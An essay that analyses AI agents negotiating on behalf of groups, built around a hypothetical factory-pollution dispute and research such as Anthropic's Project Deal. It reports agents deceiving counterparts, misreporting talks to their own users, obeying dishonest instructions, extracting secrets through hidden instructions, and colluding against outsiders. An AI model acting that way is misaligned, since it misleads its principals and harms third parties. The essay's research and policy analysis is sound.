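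Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants did not know this. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and people handed over the goods after their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

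In the mixed runs, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. They also got better prices, which Anthropic measured in several ways:

| Comparison | Deals covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same item, sold by Opus in one mixed run and by Haiku in the other | 44 items | Opus got $3.64 more |
| Regression estimate for the seller's model | All 782 deals in the four runs | Opus sold for $2.68 more |
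| Regression estimate for the buyer's model | All 782 deals in the four runs | Opus paid $2.45 less |
| Average price when Opus sold to Haiku, against Opus selling to Opus | Different goods in each group | $24.18 against $18.63 |

Press accounts tend to report these figures without distinguishing between them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, for example, lists them without explaining that they come from different methods. The $3.64 figure doesn't account for which model the buyer had. The regression holds the item constant and estimates the seller's and the buyer's advantage separately, so it better shows what each side gains. The averages in the last row differ by $5.55, more than twice the regression's estimate for the buyer's model, probably because the two groups of deals involved different goods.

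The median price was $12, so a difference of a few dollars matters. The average participant sold between two and three items per run and bought as many, so a weaker agent would have cost them roughly $14 through worse prices alone. Anthropic warns that the regression may overstate the effect because Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the test with books. Employees in six offices (201 people, according to Clubic) each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to help everyone go home with a book as well as trading for their own employee. Clubic reports that ruthless instructions raised an agent's score by 0.02 points, while running on Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions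 made no detectable difference once Anthropic accounted for the aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

The points come from Claude's ranking of the books for each person, based on a five-minute chat. That ranking agreed with the person's own on 61 per cent of pairs of books, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. So when a stronger agent won a book it ranked above another, the owner would have preferred the other book about 39 times in 100. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners. Similarly, a skilled negotiator for the factory's neighbours could win an extra million in cash for families who would rather have had quiet nights.

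### Would the losing side notice?

The people who did worse in Project Deal did not seem to mind. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals averaged 4.06. By then everyone had seen their results from all four runs, but not which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results.

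This is weaker evidence of blindness than it appears. Of these 28 people, 17 preferred the stronger agent's results. If the same share of people in general did, 61 per cent, a survey would need about 170 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference. An average of 4 can also arise when some deals seem unfair to the buyer and others to the seller. Somebody choosing between two bundles of goods may also reasonably care more about getting the snowboard than about a few dollars.

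But the prices suggest that someone with the weaker agent would have had little chance of noticing. For the 44 repeated items, the gap between the two agents' prices averaged $3.64, and the reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about $9. If the gaps followed a bell curve, someone who sold one item through both agents would see Opus get the higher price only about two times in three. Detecting the advantage reliably would take about 50 items, and nobody in the market sold nearly that many.

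An insurer that settles thousands of claims could easily make this comparison, but a neighbourhood that bargains with a local factory only once has no other settlement to compare. A union that can search a national database of contracts is in a much better position than the neighbourhood, provided the other branches' disputes resemble its own.

A group represented by an AI agent could replay its negotiation with a stronger agent to see what it would have won, a test that nobody can run with human representatives. Anthropic did something similar when it re-ran its book market dozens of times with different models. The group would need the other side's agent and mandate, or good imitations of both, and the factory is unlikely to share its mandate.

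Members could ask their own delegate whether the terms are good, but its answer may sway them more than they realise. A Russian news report, The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional data analysts chose between two defensible methods while working with an agent that favoured one of them, picked by a coin toss. The analysts took the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent without the agent's influence. Afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments as reasons for their choices, but only 15 per cent mentioned that the arguments came from the agent. The experimenters had strengthened the agent's preferences, so an ordinary agent's influence is probably smaller. But the analysts were experts working in their own field, and most residents reading a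 draft pollution settlement would lack that expertise and may be easier to sway.

### When a stronger opponent helps and when it hurts

Project Deal compared only two models and did not measure how much a better agent added to the total. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) addressed both gaps with more than 30 models and over 5,000 games. Agents divided a set of items in one game, bargained over a treaty in another, and jointly chose which public projects to fund in the third (participatory budgeting). The study varied how capable the agents were, how many took part (up to ten), and how far their interests conflicted.

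They measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a lead of 100 points means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 64 per cent of the time. More capable agents increased the total gain and also took more of it from weaker agents.

Whether the weaker side ends up better or worse off depends on which effect is bigger. In the factory dispute the full surplus is 4 million, but agents lose some of it when talks fail or drag on. The figures below are invented averages over many such disputes:

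| Agents | Surplus captured | Factory's share | Factory gains | Households gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both basic | 2.4 million | 50% | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Factory has a better one | 3.2 million | 60% | 1.92 million | 1.28 million |
| Factory has the best | 3.6 million | 70% | 2.52 million | 1.08 million |
| Both have the best | 3.8 million | 50% | 1.9 million | 1.9 million |

The factory's first upgrade gives it more than an equal share, but the households still gain because fewer deals fail. After the second upgrade, the households are worse off than when both sides had basic agents. They get 30 per cent of the 3.6 million captured, or 1.08 million, and would need a third to match their original 1.2 million.

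A stronger agent can therefore take more than a fair share well before it does the weaker side any harm. Zhang and colleagues place the crossover from fair to exploitative play "within the current frontier" of models. They also conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee an outcome that leaves both sides at least as well off. The effects differed between the games, so a single rating is unlikely to mark the crossover for every dispute.

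A Princeton undergraduate thesis, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses Nash's bargaining solution as its standard of fairness for items and treaties, and Lindahl cost sharing for public projects. Under Lindahl cost sharing, people pay in proportion to what a project is worth to them. If a park costs 100 and is worth 90 to one group and 60 to another, the first pays 60 and the second 40. If the first group's agent talked its contribution down to 45, that group would be exploiting the other.

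In the thesis, the strongest signs of exploitation appeared in the item and treaty games, while agents in participatory budgeting had more trouble coordinating when money was scarce. In the conference version, however, treaty bargaining stays more stable than the other two games when agents differ in capability. This discrepancy makes it risky to recommend any one format as safe for weak groups. Both versions also measure an agent's strength by its general chat ability, and a model that voters prefer in chat may still negotiate poorly. According to a second version of the conference abstract, results do not improve steadily with capability when interests conflict sharply, an important exception for a union and an employer fighting over wages.

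### An agent that works without being used

A strong agent can also change the rules under which everyone bargains. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes how this could happen when two players, Alice and Bob, divide a sum of money through AI agents. A regulator first sets the rules, deciding whether each side knows the other's patience, whether agents may send written messages, and whether the talks have a fixed end. Alice and Bob then each pick the language model that serves them best, given the other's pick. The regulator anticipates these picks and chooses the rules that will make the payoffs most equal.

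In the example that Shapira and colleagues work through, four models are available at first. Then Alice releases a fifth, called E:

| Situation | Alice | Bob | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules, before E exists | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Original rules, after E's release | — | — | 0.976 |
| New rules, after E's release | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

If the regulator kept the original rules, Alice would use E and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which fairness is 0.990. Neither player uses E under the new rules, but they happen to favor Alice, so she gains 0.03 and Bob loses 0.04 just because E is available. In the factory dispute, the same change in shares of the 4 million surplus would bring the factory 120,000 and cost the households 160,000, or 16 each.

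Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 such situations, using payoffs from games between 13 language models. They often found that a new model helped one player and hurt the other, and in about a third of those cases neither player ended up using it. The researchers did not observe anyone releasing a model for this purpose, and real regulators seldom rewrite their rules to maximise one number. But a company could do something similar more crudely by announcing an agent that was exceptionally persuasive in writing. A permit authority might respond by restricting both sides to exchanging monetary offers, which would prevent households from presenting medical evidence even if it was their best argument.

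Shapira and colleagues recommend rules that adapt as new agents appear, since leaving the rules fixed made the regulator's results worse in about 40 per cent of cases. But Alice exploits this adaptation. In this example the regulator would do better to keep E out of the negotiation, which would preserve the original rules and a fairness score of 1.00. A general ban on new agents would also prevent improvements, though, because when a new model improved matters, somebody was typically using it.

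### Whether the gap will close

The best models tend to become cheap within about a year, so a neighbourhood will probably soon be able to afford an agent as good as Opus 4.5. By then, the factory will have a better one. The important question is whether having a slightly weaker agent will still be as much of a disadvantage as it is now.

Bargaining theory gives one reason to think it won't. In Rubinstein's model, both sides calculate perfectly, so the split depends only on patience, not skill. A stronger agent profits from its opponent's mistakes, and against a delegate that made none, it would have an advantage only if it could wait longer. In the supply-chain tests described earlier, the most capable models hardly ever signed contracts at a loss. Inexpensive agents that reached the same standard would protect groups from the worst of these mistakes.

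Even today's best agents are far from perfect, so one side could still gain an advantage with a better one. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that agents often work out early and accurately what the other side wants, then fail to use it. Their bargaining depends more on opening offers and small local concessions than on trading one thing for another. The first models to make use of what they learn could do much better against the rest. If the factory's delegate realised that the households cared most about quiet nights, it could hold back the change in deliveries until they made a major concession in return.

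Training can widen the gap too. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that larger models often have more bargaining power, but its method trains a model specifically to negotiate, using rewards that a program can calculate from the result. A firm that signs thousands of contracts a year has the data and the motive to do this, while ten thousand households with one dispute have neither.

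Money can also buy more copies of the same model. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes how OpenAI trains agents to divide work among themselves, which turns extra computing power into better results. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents mainly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems diminishes very quickly. If he is right, a hundred agents would help the factory search 5,000 pages of air-quality records but do much less to help it judge when to concede. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that letting a single agent reason for longer did not reliably improve its bargaining.

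Access to agents is spreading unevenly. *The Dot and the Swarm*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, reports that Meta's personal agent, Muse, is at the top of Apple's App Store, and predicts that such agents will flood companies' customer service with requests for better deals. Clubic reports that Muse is free up to a limit, while OpenAI reserves its agents, called dots, for subscribers to its more expensive plans. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the negotiation contest at MIT, sees an opportunity for people who could never afford a negotiator, but warns that people who are already better off will gain the advantage if they get the best agents first.

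### Matching agents, or naming them

The simplest parity rule would require both sides to use the same model. In the invented figures above, the households gain 1.9 million when both sides have the best agent and 1.2 million when both have a basic one. Limiting the factory to a basic agent like the households' would therefore waste much of what capable agents can add. Giving the households a better agent would be preferable, but somebody must pay for it, and the factory would be 0.62 million worse off than if it alone had the best agent.

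One side can also easily gain an advantage when both have equal models. The factory could run more copies, buy better data or have its engineers write the mandate. An authority might cap spending on computing power, but it would struggle to detect work the factory did before the talks. A more practical rule would set a minimum standard for the weaker side's agent, tested on bargaining tasks with known best answers. LMArena ratings would be a poor substitute for these tests, because they reward pleasant answers to ordinary questions.

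A public agent could meet such a standard at first and fall behind later. If a city signed a five-year contract for one model while companies upgraded theirs every few months, the gap would reopen. Besides the other safeguards that public provision needs, the contract would have to tie the agent's quality to that of the agents it faces.

Disclosure costs much less. If both sides had to disclose their model and version, how much computing power it could use and whether anyone had trained it to negotiate, the households could ask for a pause to find a better agent. They could also rehearse against the factory's model. Voters asked to ratify a deal would know whether their delegate had been outmatched, which they could almost never tell from the price alone.

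The factory could use the same information. Knowing which model the households had, it could rehearse against that model thousands of times and learn which offers the model accepted too easily. It could also look for hidden instructions that made the model reveal secrets, which Vaccaro saw work between agents in the MIT contest. An independent certifier could reduce this danger by examining both agents in confidence and announcing only whether they were close in strength. Neither of Anthropic's trials tested whether people who know they have the weaker agent do anything useful about it.

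The suppliers could instead restrain the stronger agent. Clubic, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic is preparing norms for its own agents and asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the opponent. Lawyers can show some restraint because their rivals answer to the same professional rules. A factory whose agent held back would have good reason to switch to a less scrupulous supplier, unless the norm applied to every supplier. The companies setting the norms would also be selling the agents. France's competition authority has called for open standards so that no dominant firm can dictate the rules of this market.

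### Pooling money for one strong agent

A large group has an advantage in hiring an agent that it lacks in most of politics. A strike costs more as more members join, but one agent can bargain for ten thousand households for little more than the price of bargaining for ten. If the best available agent cost 100,000 for the whole dispute, no single family would buy it, but ten thousand households could split the cost equally and pay 10 each. In the invented figures, matching the factory's agent would raise the households' total gain from 1.08 million to 1.9 million, an increase of 82 per household.

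The money would still be hard to collect, because households that don't pay benefit too. About 1,220 of the 10,000 would have to contribute for the purchase to be worthwhile to those who did. A union can pay from its dues. Neighbours could agree to take the fee out of the settlement, as some lawyers' clients do, so that everybody who received money would help pay. But a supplier paid that way would prefer cash to a chimney filter, would favour a quick deal even if a slower one would be better for the households, and would charge extra for the risk that the talks failed.

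Sharing one agent is better than sending 10,000 weak agents separately, since the factory's delegate could play separate agents off against each other. But one mistake by a shared agent can harm every household. If separate agents each had a 10 per cent chance of revealing their owner's limit, about a thousand households would suffer. With one shared agent, there would be a 10 per cent chance that all 10,000 would. The group could have a second model check each message before it is sent, at little extra cost.

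The strongest model may not be the best use of the neighbours' budget. The agents in Project Swap traded well but lacked knowledge of the people they served. With 100,000 to spend, the neighbours might do better to hire a good but cheaper agent and use the rest to interview families about the smoke, the noise and the money.

Strong agents could also work together at the expense of outsiders. The Princeton thesis reports preliminary results for games with more than two agents, where stronger agents sometimes gained an even larger advantage by forming coalitions. If the neighbours and the factory both had excellent delegates, the village downwind would face two strong agents with only a weak one of its own, or none.

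## How agents and groups misstate interests, and what limits it

However strong an agent is, it works from what its group tells it, and the group may do better by telling it something false. That is one of four kinds of misrepresentation, which differ in who deceives whom:

- A group gives its own agent a false mandate, such as a limit of 10 million when its members would accept 8 million.
- An agent lies to the other side, for example about a medical study.
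- Someone invents members of a group, or claims to speak for people who never agreed.
- An agent gives its own group a false account of the talks.

An agent that misunderstands its members also misstates their interests, but nobody on its side gains from the mistake, so they all want to correct it. Research has focused more on agents that deceive than on the people who instruct them. Reid and colleagues, for example, explicitly exclude cases in which a human principal breaks agreed rules.

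### Why a group would mislead its own agent

Suppose the factory's neighbours tell their delegate to bargain as though the smoke did 10 million of harm instead of 8 million. If the delegates settle halfway between the two limits, the price rises from 10 million to 11 million. The factory can likewise tell its delegate that higher emissions are worth 9 million instead of 12 million. If both sides do this, the neighbours' delegate demands at least 10 million and the factory's delegate may pay at most 9 million, so they can't reach a deal and the 4 million surplus is lost.

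| | Factory gives its true limit, 12 million | Factory gives a false limit, 9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours give their true limit, 8 million | Each side gains 2 million | Neighbours gain 0.5 million, factory 3.5 million |
| Neighbours give a false limit, 10 million | Neighbours gain 3 million, factory 1 million | No deal |

A side gains by misstating its limit only if the other side is honest. If each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, then in one equilibrium the neighbours exaggerate 60 per cent of the time and the factory two thirds of the time. Talks then collapse in 40 per cent of disputes. The neighbours gain 1 million on average and the factory 1.4 million, whereas each would gain 2 million if both were honest.

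Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain from being unable to give way. Instructions that are hard to change can give an agent this advantage, provided the other side can see them.

Whether the factory needs to see the mandate depends on what it already knows. If it has no idea how much harm the smoke does, it may believe a claim of 10 million, and the neighbours do better to keep the mandate hidden. But if it knows that the real loss is 8 million, it might offer 9.5 million, expecting the delegate to accept. A delegate with a secret limit of 10 million would refuse, and the neighbours would miss a gain of 1.5 million. To get a better price, they must show the factory the limit before it makes its offer and convince it that they can't change the limit afterwards.

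Economists have since worked out several variations. Stephen Jones's *Have Your Lawyer Call My Lawyer* (1989) analyses bargains in which both sides use delegates. Björn Segendorff's *Delegation and Threat in Bargaining* (1998) compares delegates who only negotiate with delegates who also decide what their side does if the talks fail. The neighbours would also have to consider who makes that decision, because if they can replace a delegate that walks out with a more flexible one the next day, the factory has reason to wait.

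Exaggeration can also backfire when the other side doesn't need everybody's consent. In *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (2010), Bård Harstad shows that under majority rule, voters may want a delegate who likes a project more than they do, because that delegate is more likely to end up in the winning coalition. Suppose the factory needs the consent of two out of three neighbourhoods, each loses 2 million, and only those that consent get paid. If one claims a loss of 3 million, the factory will probably deal with the other two, and the one that exaggerated will get the smoke but no compensation. Majority rule therefore discourages high claims, but it does so by letting the factory play neighbourhoods off against one another.

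### When the agent is too restrained

A group may lie to its agent to get round the agent's own caution, even if the other side never sees the mandate. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that the most a client can gain by lying to its agent is the difference between the best result the agent could achieve after any description of the client, true or false, and the result it achieves after an honest one. Honesty is therefore the client's best choice only when the two results are equal.

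In one of Dube's examples, a safety rule limits an agent's bids to 40 per cent of the value its client reports, although the best bid would be half the true value. The client overstates the value by a quarter, so the agent makes the same bid it would have made without the rule.

Something similar could happen if the neighbours' supplier told its agents to be reasonable, for example by demanding no more than 10 per cent above a client's stated loss. If the neighbours state a loss of 8 million, their agent can ask for at most 8.8 million, but they can get it to ask for 10 million by raising the stated loss to about 9.1 million. The rule then hasn't lowered their demand, and the agent may repeat the false figure to the factory in good faith.

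Dube proves that no safety rule can at once change what the agent does for an honest client, keep honesty the client's best policy, and leave the client's best result within reach. A flat ceiling of 9 million on every demand would give the neighbours no reason to lie, because no stated loss could raise it. But it would also stop them from asking for 10 million, which the factory would be willing to pay. Dube then tested language models from five providers under a cap on their behaviour and found that clients could gain by inflating their reports to every one of them.

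The proof treats the other side's agent as fixed, so it doesn't cover a case where a factory reads the neighbours' mandate and raises its offer in response. In that case, the neighbours can gain from giving a false mandate even if their agent is perfectly loyal.

### Agents that mislead the other side

Agents also mislead their opponents when nobody has told them to. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models bargain over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. The same model played buyer and seller, each side had a price limit, and each sent a message with every offer. In some runs, one side knew both limits while the other knew only the range its opponent's limit came from. GPT-5.2, one of the five, also acted as a judge that saw both limits and scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against one's own interest).

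With all five models, the better-informed side scored between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. One seller that could have accepted as little as $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price" that was 1 per cent above cost. Outright lies were rarer, but a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about a dollar higher than its real one.

None of this deception got the agents a better deal. In theory, the side that knows both limits should take most of the surplus, but with all five models it got less than half. When only the seller knew both limits, buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured 70 per cent of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think this happened because a buyer that didn't know the seller's limit opened with a very low offer, and the seller conceded towards it despite knowing the buyer could pay more.

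Permission to deceive doesn't seem to help either. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents submitting bids deceived in more than 84 per cent of cases even when their instructions didn't mention deception. When the instructions allowed it, GPT-5's bids were more deceptive but won no more often. In multi-turn bidding, some of the stronger models won 80 per cent of the time without this permission and 66 per cent with it.

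Training agents for profit makes them harder bargainers and less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a small open-weight model only for the money it made. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45 per cent of the surplus and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller lowered the score by up to 0.72, and one training method raised the average price above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers lost money. When the model trained against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14 per cent of the surplus.

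In that last case, the messages stayed bland while the offers became unreasonable, so lying may be a by-product of the training rather than the source of the profit. These were also one-off bargains over a bag of rice, with a language model as judge, so they can't show how often an agent would lie about a child's asthma to a factory that could check the claim.

Some agents can manipulate an opposing agent into revealing private facts, as happened in the MIT contest, so they don't need to lie about their own side. According to Clubic, Vaccaro says that different tactics work against AI agents than against people, so experience with human negotiators is a poor guide to the defences a group needs.

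### Delegating in order to cheat

A machine can also make cheating more comfortable for the people who use it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so anyone who reported higher numbers than they had rolled earned more. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others handed the job to a machine:

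| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule telling the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A vague goal lets people benefit from an agent's lie without asking for it. A residents' committee that would never tell its agent to claim falsely that forty children have asthma might still tell it to "get as much as you can". A mandate form could reduce this temptation by asking the committee to list every factual claim it wants its agent to make. But even people who had to write explicit rules cheated more than people who reported for themselves.

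Language models also followed dishonest instructions more often than human agents did. When people's written instructions asked for full cheating, four models complied in about 95 per cent of cases. In a second task, where people declared earnings for tax, the models complied in about 60 per cent. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests, although refusing cost them money. General reminders about fairness barely changed most models' behaviour. An explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best.

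The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and nobody on the other side of these tasks could ask for evidence. People also didn't request more cheating from machines than from human agents when they wrote instructions for the die rolls. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people dealing with a language model behaved about equally well whether their partner had chosen to delegate or the model had taken over at random, which is another reason not to assume that delegation makes people behave less decently.

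Groups might still choose dishonest agents on purpose. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment with human delegates in which people tended to pick whoever would give away the least money. Köbis and colleagues found that people who could compare agents' past reports preferred the dishonest agents. If lying began to win better settlements than it does now, groups that chose agents by results would reward suppliers whose agents lied.

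### Invented neighbours

The best-documented cases of invented supporters come from public consultations, where comments are easy to send. In 2017, America's communications regulator asked for views on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, using real people's names without their consent. A college student who opposed the repeal sent another 7.7 million under made-up names.

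Those campaigns relied on fairly simple software, but a language model can make every comment different. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all comments on the plan, and readers in a test couldn't reliably tell them from human ones. Weiss then withdrew them.

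In a more recent case, from 2025, Southern California's air-quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing new rules on gas heaters, sent through a campaign platform that uses AI. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that when staff contacted a few of the named senders, some said they had not written any comment. The regulator's board rejected the rules, though the comments may not have decided the vote.

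In a negotiation over money, invented members can hurt the real ones. Suppose someone adds 2,000 fake households to the list of 10,000 real ones and claims a loss of 800 for each. The neighbours' stated loss rises to 9.6 million and the price to 10.8 million, or 900 per household. The real households get 9 million, a million less than with an honest list, and whoever controls the fake ones collects 1.8 million. The factory could also invent residents to win a vote. If real households rejected a deal by 5,400 votes to 4,600, a thousand fake supporters would reverse the result.

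Union law shows how to check a group's size without exposing its members. American workers who want an election on union representation must normally show that at least 30 per cent of the workforce supports holding one, usually with signed cards. A federal agency checks the cards, and the employer doesn't learn who signed. An independent body could do the same for a neighbourhood by comparing names with addresses. It wouldn't need to contact everyone, because if 5 per cent of the 10,000 names were false, a random check of 60 would find at least one false name about 95 per cent of the time.

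Such a check must also cover what people have agreed to. The broadband campaign used the names of real people, so checking them against an address book would have confirmed many. Even a real household that approved the mandate may have overstated its loss.

### A false account of the talks

An agent can easily mislead members who rely on its summary. In one of Pan and colleagues' simulated negotiations, an agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Another said it would close the deal unless its user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

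Such reports made no difference to what the agents earned, so a union can't detect them by checking whether it got a good contract. Somebody has to compare the agent's reports with the messages it exchanged with the other side, which is how Pan and colleagues found them.

Such a comparison works only if someone other than the agent keeps the record. The negotiating platform could save each message as an agent sends it, in a form that nobody can alter later. It would also have to save what the agent told its own side. An independent auditor could hold that part, because it would include the group's limit and perhaps members' medical details, which the other side must not be able to read.

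### What lawyers may say

People who negotiate for a living also mislead one another, and the rules of the legal profession permit some of it. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements of material fact to others. Its official comment adds that estimates of value, and statements about what settlement a client would accept, ordinarily don't count as statements of fact. Negotiators call this kind of exaggeration puffery. If an agent for the factory's neighbours followed the same rule, it would have to draw these distinctions:

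| What the agent says | What is true | Under the lawyers' rule |
|---|---|---|
| "My clients won't take less than 10 million" | They would take 8 million | Ordinarily allowed |
| "A medical survey put the harm at 10 million" | There was no survey | Forbidden |
| "All 10,000 households support this demand" | Only 6,000 do | Forbidden |

In the Association's example from labour negotiations, an employer's lawyer is not allowed to say that a benefit would cost $100 per employee while knowing that it would cost $20.

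American labour law sometimes requires proof as well. In *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing* (1956), a company said that a raise of ten cents an hour would put it out of business, but wouldn't let the union see its accounts. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that the company had failed to bargain in good faith. Later decisions generally don't require an employer to open its books if it says only that it doesn't want to pay. An AI delegate that said its employer couldn't afford a raise, when the employer simply didn't want to give one, could accidentally create a legal duty to open the books.

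Lawyers' rules would not prevent the collapse in the factory example, because both sides lied only about their limits, which the rules don't forbid. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that no code of conduct could remove the incentive to lie in this way. The rules also cover only what a lawyer knows, so if the neighbours give their agent a false figure for their loss, the agent can repeat it without knowingly lying. One of Pan and colleagues' agents called its user's flexible target non-negotiable. A lawyer's duty to the other side might have permitted that bluff, but the user had told the agent not to invent a stricter limit.

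The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms on how its agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit, the report relies on two people familiar with the company's thinking. The "negotiating norms" would apply to agents whose users have conflicting interests. The Insider adds that the company is studying how insistent agents should be. Anthropic declined to comment, so the norms may change or never appear.

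The company is also considering how far an agent should trust other agents. Too much suspicion would punish honest groups. If the factory's delegate assumed that everyone exaggerated by a quarter, it would treat an honest claim of 8 million as 6.4 million and settle at 9.2 million instead of 10 million. Neighbours who did exaggerate by a quarter would get 10 million, so honest groups would soon learn to exaggerate too.

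Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. Agents might need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether they have understood their client. Such a test would catch an agent that had misunderstood its client, but an agent that had correctly understood a client's lie would pass.

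### Signed mandates and penalties

The digitally signed mandate that Anthropic is considering would help prevent some kinds of misrepresentation and could encourage others. A signature can show that an agent has authority to settle, and it stops the agent or its group from later inventing different instructions. But it can also make a false limit more effective. If the neighbours publish a signed mandate that forbids settling for less than 10 million, and the factory can see that they cannot change it, the neighbours have the visible, inflexible instructions that Schelling described. The factory could also publish a signed mandate with a ceiling of 9 million.

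A better mandate would show the factory that the agent may settle on behalf of the group, while an auditor kept the agent's limit sealed. It would also list the facts that the agent may assert, such as the number of households and the results of a health survey, with the evidence for each. After the talks, the auditor could check the agent's messages against this list. The agent would be at fault if it had claimed a survey that wasn't listed, but whoever signed the mandate would be at fault if a listed survey never took place.

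Penalties work best when this kind of checking is reliable. Suppose a fabricated survey would raise the neighbours' payment by 1 million. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the penalty must exceed 10 million, about as much as the whole settlement, to make the lie unprofitable on average. If a record of the talks raises that chance to eight in ten, a penalty of just over 1.25 million is enough. Such penalties can't deter the neighbours from overstating how much they dislike the smoke, because nobody can prove what the true figure was.

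The law must also reach the people who benefit from a lie. Several companies that supplied fake comments on net neutrality paid penalties, but the broadband companies that had funded the campaign didn't, because investigators found no evidence that they knew about the fraud. Groups could similarly remain unaware of their AI agents' lies by setting a vague goal and never reading the messages. Making groups responsible for whatever their agents assert would close this gap. But a penalty of 1.25 million would cost each of the 10,000 households 125, including those who didn't know what their committee had written. Fining the people who signed the mandate would be fairer, though few residents would then volunteer to sign one.

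## How agents collude, and against whom

Two agents can follow their mandates exactly, tell each other only the truth and still do harm together. Agents may collude against their principals, serving each other or a supplier against the interests of the people they represent. They may also collude against outsiders, which serves their principals well but harms people who have no part in the talks.

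Suppose the factory's higher emissions would also cost a village downwind 6 million, and the village has no delegate and no right to refuse. The factory pays its neighbours 10 million as before, and each side gains 2 million. With the village's loss included, the three groups are 2 million worse off in total.

The delegates could do even better for their principals. A taller chimney might cost the factory 1 million and carry most of the smoke over the neighbours' roofs. If that cut the neighbours' loss from 8 to 3 million and raised the village's from 6 to 11 million, the surplus that the two sides share would double:

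| Deal | Factory | Neighbours | Village | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher emissions, 10 million payment | +2 million | +2 million | −6 million | −2 million |
| Taller chimney too, 7 million payment | +4 million | +4 million | −11 million | −3 million |

Similarly, tall chimneys at power stations in Britain and the United States in the twentieth century cleaned up the air nearby and sent sulphur farther away.

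Both deals look like successes to those taking part in the talks. The delegates keep to their mandates, nobody lies, the two sides split the gains evenly and their members vote yes. The delegates would earn full marks in an experiment that scored them on the surplus they captured, and the taller chimney would count as the kind of creative solution that good negotiators find. An auditor would find no secret messages, and no mention of the village's loss unless somebody had thought to record it.

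If the village did have a right to refuse, it would need 6 million and the neighbours 8 million, and the total of 14 million is more than the factory's 12 million. The first deal is therefore profitable only because the village is absent. A smaller loss is harder to judge. If the village stood to lose 3 million, the other two could compensate it in full and still share 1 million. If they kept the money instead, the village would be worse off, even though an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the deal.

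### When delegates work for each other

Delegates that only haggle over a price can't easily cheat both sides, because whatever one side loses, the other gains. Both sides lose, however, when the delegates leave out a term that would have added to the surplus. In the earlier example, ending night deliveries added 1 million. If the delegates agreed to drop the subject to avoid another round of questions to their members, each side would lose half a million. The members would see a normal-looking deal and couldn't tell whether the delegates had colluded or just overlooked the subject.

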